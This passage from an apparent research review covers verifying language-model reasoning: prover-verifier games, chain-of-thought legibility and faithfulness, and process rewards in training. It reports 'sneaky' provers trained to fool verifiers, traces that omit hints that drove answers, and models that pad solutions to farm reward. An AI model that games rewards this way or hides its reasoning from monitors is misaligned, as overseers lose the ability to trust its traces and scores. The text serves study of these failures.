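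In each round, the verifier first learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, and the prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. In the first round, all the verifier's examples come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from earlier helpful and sneaky provers. Both models restart from their original versions each round, so only the verifier's examples change.

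The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. Here are four invented solutions to one problem, with the reward each would earn in either role:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| B, right | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
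| C, right | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is right, but the helpful prover still loses a point for it because the solution's score isn't above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that ranked correctness above convincingness, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell which one wrote a solution without checking it.

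The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. One early solution that scored well was supposed to count unsold glasses of lemonade, but consisted mostly of speculation about why the seller was selling them. A later one, which calculated how much paint three rooms need, had only one arithmetic error. It added the areas correctly to get 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three.

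The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

### Could people check the solutions?

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

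The team then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper. As the answer-only training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate. The decline was steepest on problems the prover often got wrong, where checking matters most.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, contractors judged them about as accurately as the untrained prover's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is fairly good evidence that text written for a small model can also suit a hurried person. The team collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors and discarded those of four who did no better than chance.

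The evidence that people found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues note that poorly chosen training settings might also explain both failures.

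The contractors and the verifier both judged whole solutions. The prover's rewards came from the answer key, so nothing in the game directly penalised a right answer reached by wrong steps. The 45-second limit also meant that the study tested only one kind of legibility, and a reader with more time might have coped better with the long solutions.

### Does readable reasoning have to be less accurate?

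Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in the game a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this loss at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for training on answers alone. They ran a similar game with much weaker models (a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier) and found a larger gap. The prover solved 22.3% of the problems, while a model trained only to get the answer solved 57.0%.

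Both teams suspect that the tax arises because the same text has to both solve the problem and explain the solution. A model may solve problems best by trying things out and repeating itself, which makes for a poor explanation. Kim and Lee therefore left the answer-only solver unchanged and trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. The translator plays both roles in the game, but in its helpful role it must keep the solver's answer.

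Translating the solver's solutions removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, and 99.8% of them gave the same answer as the solver. Kim and Lee say the translations were generally shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people.

However, the translator only has to preserve the final answer. If the solver reaches the right answer through a false step, the translator can write a sound argument instead. This helps someone who wants a checkable solution, but anyone trying to check the solver's own steps is now checking another model's work. Similarly, ChatGPT turned a deliberately wrong proof into a valid Lean proof of the same theorem.

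### What answer-only training does to the text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also came to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning traces while training on rewards for final answers. When training DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the traces easier for most people to read but lowered performance slightly.

Reasoning text can also be nonsensical in any language. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes further training of small models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Several set-ups reached high accuracy on mathematics while producing traces with nonsensical fragments, especially at high temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random.

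Perhaps more often, the text stays fluent but becomes vague. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* with a test they call *sufficiency of reasoning*. They delete the final answer wherever it appears in a trace, then ask another model for the answer twice, once with only the trace and once with both the trace and the question. The trace passes if the two answers match.

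When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on final answers in 40 tasks, sufficiency fell in 17 of them. In a task about manipulating matrices, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to a rough plan without the intermediate results. A verifier can read such a plan easily but has little to check. Sufficiency rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

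The test is rough. A trace can fail merely because it doesn't restate the problem, which a real verifier normally has. As Yu and colleagues point out, a trace can also pass with steps missing if what remains is enough to identify the answer.

Two changes improved the traces. One was training the model on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The other was adding a reward that included sufficiency, which matched the accuracy of answer-only training. So better traces don't always reduce accuracy, although this target is easier than the one in the prover-verifier game because nobody was trying to fool the second model with a convincing wrong solution.

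### Readable to whom?

Two studies of DeepSeek-R1's traces seem to contradict each other. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 to 4 for how easily the user could follow them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum, despite occasionally switching to Chinese, and the other four models scored between 97.3% and 99.9%.

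Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people instead. Each person saw five questions about the timing of events, with one of four kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's own traces came last:

| Kind of reasoning | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
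| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Short trace written by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Both results can be right. Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that ended in a right answer, and they deliberately didn't penalise length or wrong turns. Their grader can also read thousands of words without tiring, while the people in the other study had to make that effort themselves. But those people only rated how easy the reasoning seemed, and nobody tested whether they could find an error in it.

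Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy for three of them. Developers might therefore keep using these traces even though they are hard to read.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a weak model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning trace and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. Suppose the weak model solves the problem 20% of the time after seeing a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 80% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. The trace's *transfer utility* is the average of these, 60%.

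A trace could score well just by stating the answer early. To rule this out, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appears, and the ranking of the models stayed similar.

They compared 12 reasoning models on mathematics, science and law-school logic puzzles. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in transfer utility. They then asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. The table shows the results for three of the reasoning models on mathematics. F1 combines the share of wrong traces that the judge flagged and the share of its flags that were right.

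| Model that wrote the traces | Average accuracy | Transfer rank | F1, inserted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 83.2 | 47.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 93.4 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 90.1 | 84.6 |

In mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility had fewer false alarms. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of flags that were right was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones (1 means identical rankings). After adjusting for trace length, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.48. The result for natural errors is less certain, partly because the models made them on problems of different difficulty.

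On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model often lacks the necessary facts, no matter how clearly the trace uses them. The claim about the patient's kidneys raised the same problem.

Choosing solutions with a process reward model (PRM) probably won't make them more legible either. The average step score from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was almost uncorrelated with transfer utility. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, so what helps a weak model may annoy a person.

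### Long traces full of abandoned attempts

A verifier reading a long trace has to keep track of which claims the model later dropped. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by summarising the trace first. Another language model keeps only the steps that contribute to the final answer, removing repeated calculations, failed attempts and assumptions that the generator rejected. The verifier, also called OPV, then looks for the first error in the summary.

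The trace for x² = 5x divides by x, then drops that step because x could be 0 and factors the equation instead. The summary would contain only the factoring and the two solutions. OPV doesn't receive the withdrawn division, so that step can't count against the solution.

Shorter solutions are also easier for people to label. Wu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 expert annotations, mostly for solutions on which repeated checks by the current OPV disagreed. They trained the verifier with a reward of −1 for marking a flawed solution as correct or a correct one as flawed. If it correctly marks a solution as flawed but picks the wrong step, the reward shrinks with the distance from the right step.

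The table shows each verifier's F1 score for finding the exact first error in a solution, or correctly reporting that there is none, without seeing the answer key. Each verifier checked every solution eight times, and the majority verdict counted. OPV-Bench contains summarised solutions and includes harder problems than ProcessBench.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OPV, 32B | 76.8 | 74.7 |
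| The model OPV started from, 32B | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.3 | 64.1 |

OPV leads on its own benchmark, OPV-Bench, but not on ProcessBench. Some of that lead may come from training on the same kind of summaries and expert labels that OPV-Bench uses. The expert labels still seem useful, since OPV beats the model it started from by more than three points on both benchmarks.

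Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on a widely used set of training solutions that other researchers had filtered only by final answer. They estimate that 7.0% of these solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is close to the experts' assessment.

With OPV, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 55.2% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Much of that gain probably comes from having many solutions to choose from, since majority voting alone helped a similar model almost as much in experiments by Montgomery and colleagues.

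OPV relies heavily on the summariser being accurate. If the summariser corrects an error without noting it, OPV approves an argument that the generator didn't write, and if it leaves out a necessary step, OPV may reject a sound argument. Summarising also discards failed attempts, which may not matter for marking a solution but could matter a great deal when monitoring for signs that a model considered doing something dangerous.

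When a task is regular enough, a fixed format like the one the chess models learned makes a summary unnecessary. But a model may drift from the format unless training rewards sticking to it, and it is hard to imagine a format that would suit a legal argument or a search for a software bug.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Sometimes the trace omits steps entirely. Emmons and colleagues separately scored *coverage*, or whether a trace contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same answer. The five models scored between 95.3% and 99.4%. In some of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the grader found that the reasoning never mentioned or supported the final solution.

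A language model can do part of its work in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in tasks where training had produced written reasoning that was vague and had little effect on the answer. Models trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well or better on those tasks.

Emmons and colleagues warn that future designs could adopt *latent reasoning*, in which a model works through intermediate steps in its activations instead of in words. A summariser would have no written steps to summarise. A translator could still write an argument for the answer, but it would be a new argument rather than a record of how the model got there.

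Companies can also withhold the reasoning text. Roytburg and colleagues excluded commercial models from their comparison because the providers share only summaries of the reasoning.

With access to a model's activations, one can try to read those instead of the written steps. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a verifier that takes only the generator's activations at the end of each step and turns the whole sequence into one score for the solution. The verifier has only about 2 million parameters and is trained on final answers, so nobody has to label any steps.

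With a small Qwen generator on grade-school problems, HSRM picked a correct solution out of eight 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a text-reading verifier of similar size. But that verifier is a weak baseline. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, it picked the correct one 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance, while HSRM did so 71.4% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which also reads text, did about as well as HSRM on grade-school problems and better on harder ones, especially AIME.

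The clearest advantage is that scoring a solution takes less computation. Li and Zhu estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 times less than with the large PRM, because the generator has already computed the activations.

Reading the individual steps added little. A version of HSRM that read only the activations at the end of the solution scored 86.1%, almost the same as the full version. For generators that think at length before writing up a solution, HSRM did better when it read only the write-up. On MATH problems with a 4-billion-parameter generator, it preferred the right solution in 88.4% of pairs, compared with 67.2% when it also read the thinking. Li and Zhu suggest that activations during the thinking may reflect doubts and mistakes that the model later resolves. OPV's summaries remove the same kind of material from the text.

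HSRM loses most of the benefits of step-level verification. A single score doesn't show which step failed, and a person who doubts the score has no explanation of it to inspect. Li and Zhu also trained a separate verifier for each generator. HSRM isn't ready for models that reason without writing, because it uses line breaks and punctuation to decide where each step ends.

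## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A verifier can judge every step of a trace correctly and still reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has been trained on the pen problem so often that it has memorized the answer, 30. It may still write "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30". Both steps are valid, but the model would have answered 30 without them, so checking them shows only that the written work is correct. If the model had written 38 instead of 36, correcting that step wouldn't have improved the answer.

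The usual test is to alter a step in the trace and have the model continue from there. For example, a researcher might change "3 × 12 = 36" to "3 × 12 = 46" and delete everything after it. If the model continues with "46 − 6 = 40", its answer depends on the step. If it still gives the original answer, 30, without correcting the step, the answer may not depend on the step at all. The model might also write "wait, 3 × 12 is 36" and correct the error.

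### Changing one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test about 21,000 times on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and harder puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). They kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly in at least three steps.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the change | Corrected it | Wrong answer |
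|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable. A language model sorted the other cases into "ignored" and "corrected", and rewording its instructions changed the share labeled "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a false step led to a wrong answer. But the kind of error also varied, since Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in GSM8K and inserted false statements elsewhere. To separate the two effects, they tried false statements in GSM8K and changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic puzzles. The false statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and the changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. The kind of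 error still mattered within the arithmetic puzzles, though, where false statements led to wrong answers in at most 24.2% of cases.

A model may use a written step and still reach the same answer after that step is changed. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia into the models' reasoning. The models usually recovered, though less reliably when the change came early. In some settings, recovery more than tripled the length of the reasoning, which is hard to explain if the models weren't using what was written.

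Traces also contain redundant steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy. If a trace calculates 3 × 12 = 36 and then confirms it with 12 + 12 + 12, deleting either line leaves another that gives 36. Testing one step at a time can therefore understate how much the answer depends on the whole trace.

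Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test but have no results from it yet. The tester changes one claim, leaves the rest alone, and records in advance which way the answer should move. In the pen example, changing the step to "46" should raise the answer to 40. If the answer fell to 12 instead, that would show that the change had confused the model, not that the model had used the step.

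### Training on traces that belong to other problems

If models work by following their written steps, training them on irrelevant steps should make their answers much worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace listing the squares that A\*, a standard search algorithm, explored on the way to the goal. A program can check every line of such a trace. For some models, they gave each maze a trace from a different maze but kept its correct path.

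They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, using 50,000 mazes and traces in ordinary language. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, both in mazes like those it trained on and in an unfamiliar type with long corridors.

| Model | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | With correct traces | With swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Familiar | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
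| Small model | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The small models needed traces, but the traces apparently didn't have to be correct. None of the swapped model's traces was a valid search of the maze it was given. Even the model trained on correct traces wrote a valid search and then gave a path that didn't match it in about 8% of all its attempts.

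Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this. They are consistent in that the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one. But it did no better than the model trained on paths alone, while correct traces added 21 points in the long-corridor mazes. So the content of the traces did matter for the pretrained model where there was room to improve.

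Results from other tasks are mixed too. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about supplied texts. The model scored higher with wrong traces than with correct ones on questions about the timing of events (63.9% versus 52.9%), lower on real search queries (20.3% versus 26.3%) and about the same on simple stories. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly higher with correct traces on the timing questions as well.

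Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the traces in different ways before training a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on correct traces. Traces that ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1%, and traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0%. But with every digit replaced, accuracy fell to 2.7%. Shuffling all the steps removed the gain, leaving accuracy at 56.1%.

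Li and colleagues conclude that when a model learns from reasoning traces, the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. A trace with wrong numbers can still show a model when to check a result or try another method. However, this doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. A model could learn good habits from faulty examples and still depend heavily on its own steps.

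### Computing over dots

Writing more text also lets a model do more computation, regardless of the text's content. Researchers isolate that effect by replacing the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a tiny model to decide whether any three items in a list of number sequences sum to a number ending in zero in every position. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but scored 100% when it could write a string of dots first. To learn to use the dots, it had to be trained on written examples whose steps could all be done in parallel. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots.

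Some large models now benefit from fillers without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put fillers between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The researchers could recover the hidden intermediate values from the models' activations in 82% to 94% of cases across four kinds of task. When they copied DeepSeek V3's activations at the fillers from one problem to another, the answer changed about 35% of the time, which shows that the model was using work that doesn't appear in the text.

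But dots can't replace all written reasoning. They let a model do more calculations in parallel, while written steps let it use one result to calculate the next. Pfau and colleagues explain that, according to theory, models need written steps for some long chains of dependent calculations, such as tracking a deck of cards through many shuffles. Brauer and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its equations, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down, as one would expect if it was calculating as it went.

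### Reasons that the trace leaves out

In another group of experiments, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether it appears in the trace. If the hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in the trace, the trace omits part of what caused the answer.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Using different hints, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

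*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint without reasoning unfaithfully, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. For step-level verification, it also matters whether the hint is correct. No valid argument leads to a wrong answer, so a careful check of the steps can still expose a model that followed a misleading hint. If the hint is correct, the model may take its answer from the hint and then write a flawless argument for that answer, and the check will find nothing wrong.

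Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared easy and hard hints in eleven models. An easy hint stated an answer in the text around the question, while a hard hint required the model to work the answer out, usually by arithmetic. They measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it gave that answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points with easy hints and 5 with hard ones. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed hard hints too, but almost always mentioned them.

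The models may have had to write out the calculation to use a hard hint. Dhoot and colleagues can't rule out that some models failed to decode the hint or were less willing to follow it once they had to reason openly. The models also tended to mention hints they could have decoded silently, so the need to write out the calculation doesn't fully explain why they mentioned hints.

### When the written steps do the work

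In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, to see when it settles on its answer. They studied only traces that had clearly helped. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. On average, GPT-OSS-20B reached this sentence between 43% and 68% of the way through its traces, depending on the task, and a Gemma model reached it after 13% to 23%.

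They then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025. When the changes came after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same. When the changes came before the boundary and the model had to answer there, only 61% did. The answers depended on the early steps, while much of the later checking and doubting made almost no difference.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that how much the answer depends on the written steps varies with the difficulty of the question. On easy MMLU questions, they could read the final answer from a model's activations long before the trace revealed it, and stopping early saved up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, stopping early saved up to 30%.

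How difficult a task is for a particular model reconciles many of these findings. A model relies on its written steps when it can't answer without them, and has little need for them otherwise. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by subtracting a model's accuracy without written reasoning from its accuracy with it. For multiplying large numbers, the gap was at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. The same written multiplication may therefore be essential for one model and almost unnecessary for another, and a stronger model may need fewer of its steps.

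In the Anthropic study, models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict this. But a hint that gives away the answer makes a hard question easy, and according to the study, its tasks didn't require written reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also found that model family had a stronger effect than difficulty on how much of a trace came after the answer had settled.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even if they leave things out. METR suggests treating a trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story about how the model thinks. People likewise write down the carried digits in a long multiplication but not in 3 × 12.

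### What each use requires

Using step checks to choose among finished solutions only requires that sound steps correlate with right answers. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and sound steps appear in 54 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. Picking at random from the 64 solutions with sound steps gives a right answer 84% of the time, compared with 60% when picking from all 100. This works even if no answer depended on any written step. The correlation might exist because a model that knows the subject tends both to write sound steps and to answer correctly.

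The correlation between correct steps and correct answers can disappear, though. The maze model trained on swapped traces found a valid path in 83.3% of familiar mazes, but a perfect step checker would reject all of its solutions. Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers in two small models trained on wrong traces. Anyone ranking solutions by their steps should first check that the correlation holds for the model that generated them.

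When a verifier guides a search, replacing a bad step helps only if the model uses the replacement. On grade-school problems it could already solve, Gemma 2 still got the right answer after 96% of the harmful changes to its steps, so fixing a step would rarely have changed the result. On the harder puzzles, a false step often led to a wrong answer, and catching it before the model continued could have prevented that.

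A mathematician who needs only a valid proof can check it without knowing whether the model relied on the written steps to find it. But a hospital that wants to certify that a model will dose the next patient safely needs to know whether its answers depend on those steps. If the model wrote a sound argument about kidney function but took the dose from a hint in the notes, checking the argument gives little evidence of what the model will do when the hint is missing or wrong.

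If the aim of training is better answers, rewarding a step also requires that the answer depend on it. Otherwise the reward may improve only the text, as it did for the chess models whose analysis became much more accurate while their choice of moves barely changed. A step's advantage, which is how much it changes the chance of a right answer, roughly measures this dependence. A correct recheck after the commitment boundary would have an advantage near zero, but a verifier that scores validity would still give it the highest score.

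## What happens when step scores are used as a training reward?

A verifier that gives full marks to a redundant recheck does little harm when it only ranks finished solutions, but it can do more in training, because the generator changes in response to the scores. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains a flaw that the verifier wrongly scores as excellent. In best-of-8, such a solution is among the candidates for fewer than 1% of problems. In reinforcement learning, the flaw is rewarded each time it appears, so it becomes more likely. If its odds rise by 5% with every update, it will be in about 95% of solutions after 200 updates.

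The generator can exploit the scores even when all of them are correct. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to every acceptable step, and the reward is the sum of the scores. A five-step solution gets a reward of 4.5. Padding it to 20 steps with trivial but true remarks raises the reward to 18, whether or not the answer is right. This padding adds nothing if each step is instead rewarded for the change in prefix success probability, which is the chance of reaching a right answer from the steps so far. If that chance is 0.6 before and after a remark, the reward for the remark is 0.

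In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for right answers plus the sum of a process reward model's (PRM's) step scores. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), followed by one-word steps such as "ready" and "nothing". Even the one-word steps scored above 0.1, and no score was negative, so the model could raise its reward by adding empty steps. The solution earned 146.42, while a right answer was worth 5.

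Before training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%. When the summed step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data, then got worse.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In 2024, DeepSeek used step rewards to train a model called DeepSeekMath. The company standardised the step scores within each group of solutions, much as DM-PRM later did, and credited each step with the sum of its own standardised score and those of all later steps. Setlur and colleagues put the benefit of such rewards at only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards.

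Standardising the scores doesn't stop padding. If the average score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a trivial step that scores 0.9 earns +1, and 15 of them earn +15. When Gao and colleagues tried this method, accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass through the data to 12.4% after the fifth. A short training run can therefore make the reward look much less harmful than a longer run would.

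*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) explains why DeepSeek's researchers dropped PRMs. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are difficult to collect at scale. They also wrote that a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process. They agreed that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, but found the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. They gave no figures for these attempts, so it's hard to tell which problem mattered most.

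Cui, Yuan and colleagues describe much the same difficulties in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). They add that an incorrect step can help a model reach the answer by ruling out a possibility, which makes it unclear how to score the step.

### Removing the reward for padding

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.95 becomes 0 and a score of 0.4 becomes −0.5, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot increase its reward.

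The second, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The answer reward covers the last step, so the step before it keeps its full score. If the three steps before the last score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, they earn 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. These rewards add up to 0.9 from the first step onwards and 0.8 from the second, which are those steps' own scores. Padding added after a step therefore can't increase the credit that step gets.

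Using both repairs prevented the collapse, but accuracy was only 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for answer rewards alone. With simpler remedies, such as subtracting a fixed penalty for each step or adjusting for length, some repetitive solutions still scored higher than correct ones in tests with artificial padding.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another formula, which rewards each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct. A step scored 0.9 then earns about −0.11, so five such steps earn −0.53 and twenty earn −2.11. Padding now lowers the total reward, but an empty solution earns 0, the highest possible total. Clip has the same weakness. Rewards that only subtract points have to be combined with a reward for solving the problem.

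Padding is still a problem in 2026. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its reward for one calculus problem gives 1 for the right answer, 117, and 0.6 for a known near miss, 118, regardless of the steps. Other answers get the process reward model's score, and the reward subtracts 0.3 if the model repeats steps without reaching 117. Listing near misses is practical for one problem but would be a lot of work for thousands.

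### Using the lowest score

People who use a PRM to choose among solutions often go by the lowest step score, while training normally adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, consider this the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and use the minimum in training as well. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Here are invented scores for a solution that goes wrong at the third step:

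| Step | Score | Credit if scores are summed | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a plan | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Restate the known quantities | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Make a false calculation | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Continue from the false result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the plan most, even though the solution fails. In experiments, this taught the model to write plans without solving anything. Using the lowest step score as the reward instead discourages every step up to the error, much as a wrong final answer would. It also makes padding pointless, because adding good steps doesn't raise the lowest score.

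They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests, with step scores combined by taking the minimum.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer rewards only | Step rewards only | Step rewards, plus answers to 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
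| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training of the larger Math model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average accuracy was around 30%, well below where it had started. Versions trained with the minimum step score as the reward reached the same accuracy on MATH as answer-only training in about 30% as many updates.

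The 53.3% average depends heavily on one small test. The model scored 82.5% on AMC 2023 with the combined reward and 60.0% with answer rewards, a difference of nine problems out of 40. On the other four tests, its average rose only from 45.3% to about 46%. The other two models gained less overall, but their gains were spread across more of the tests.

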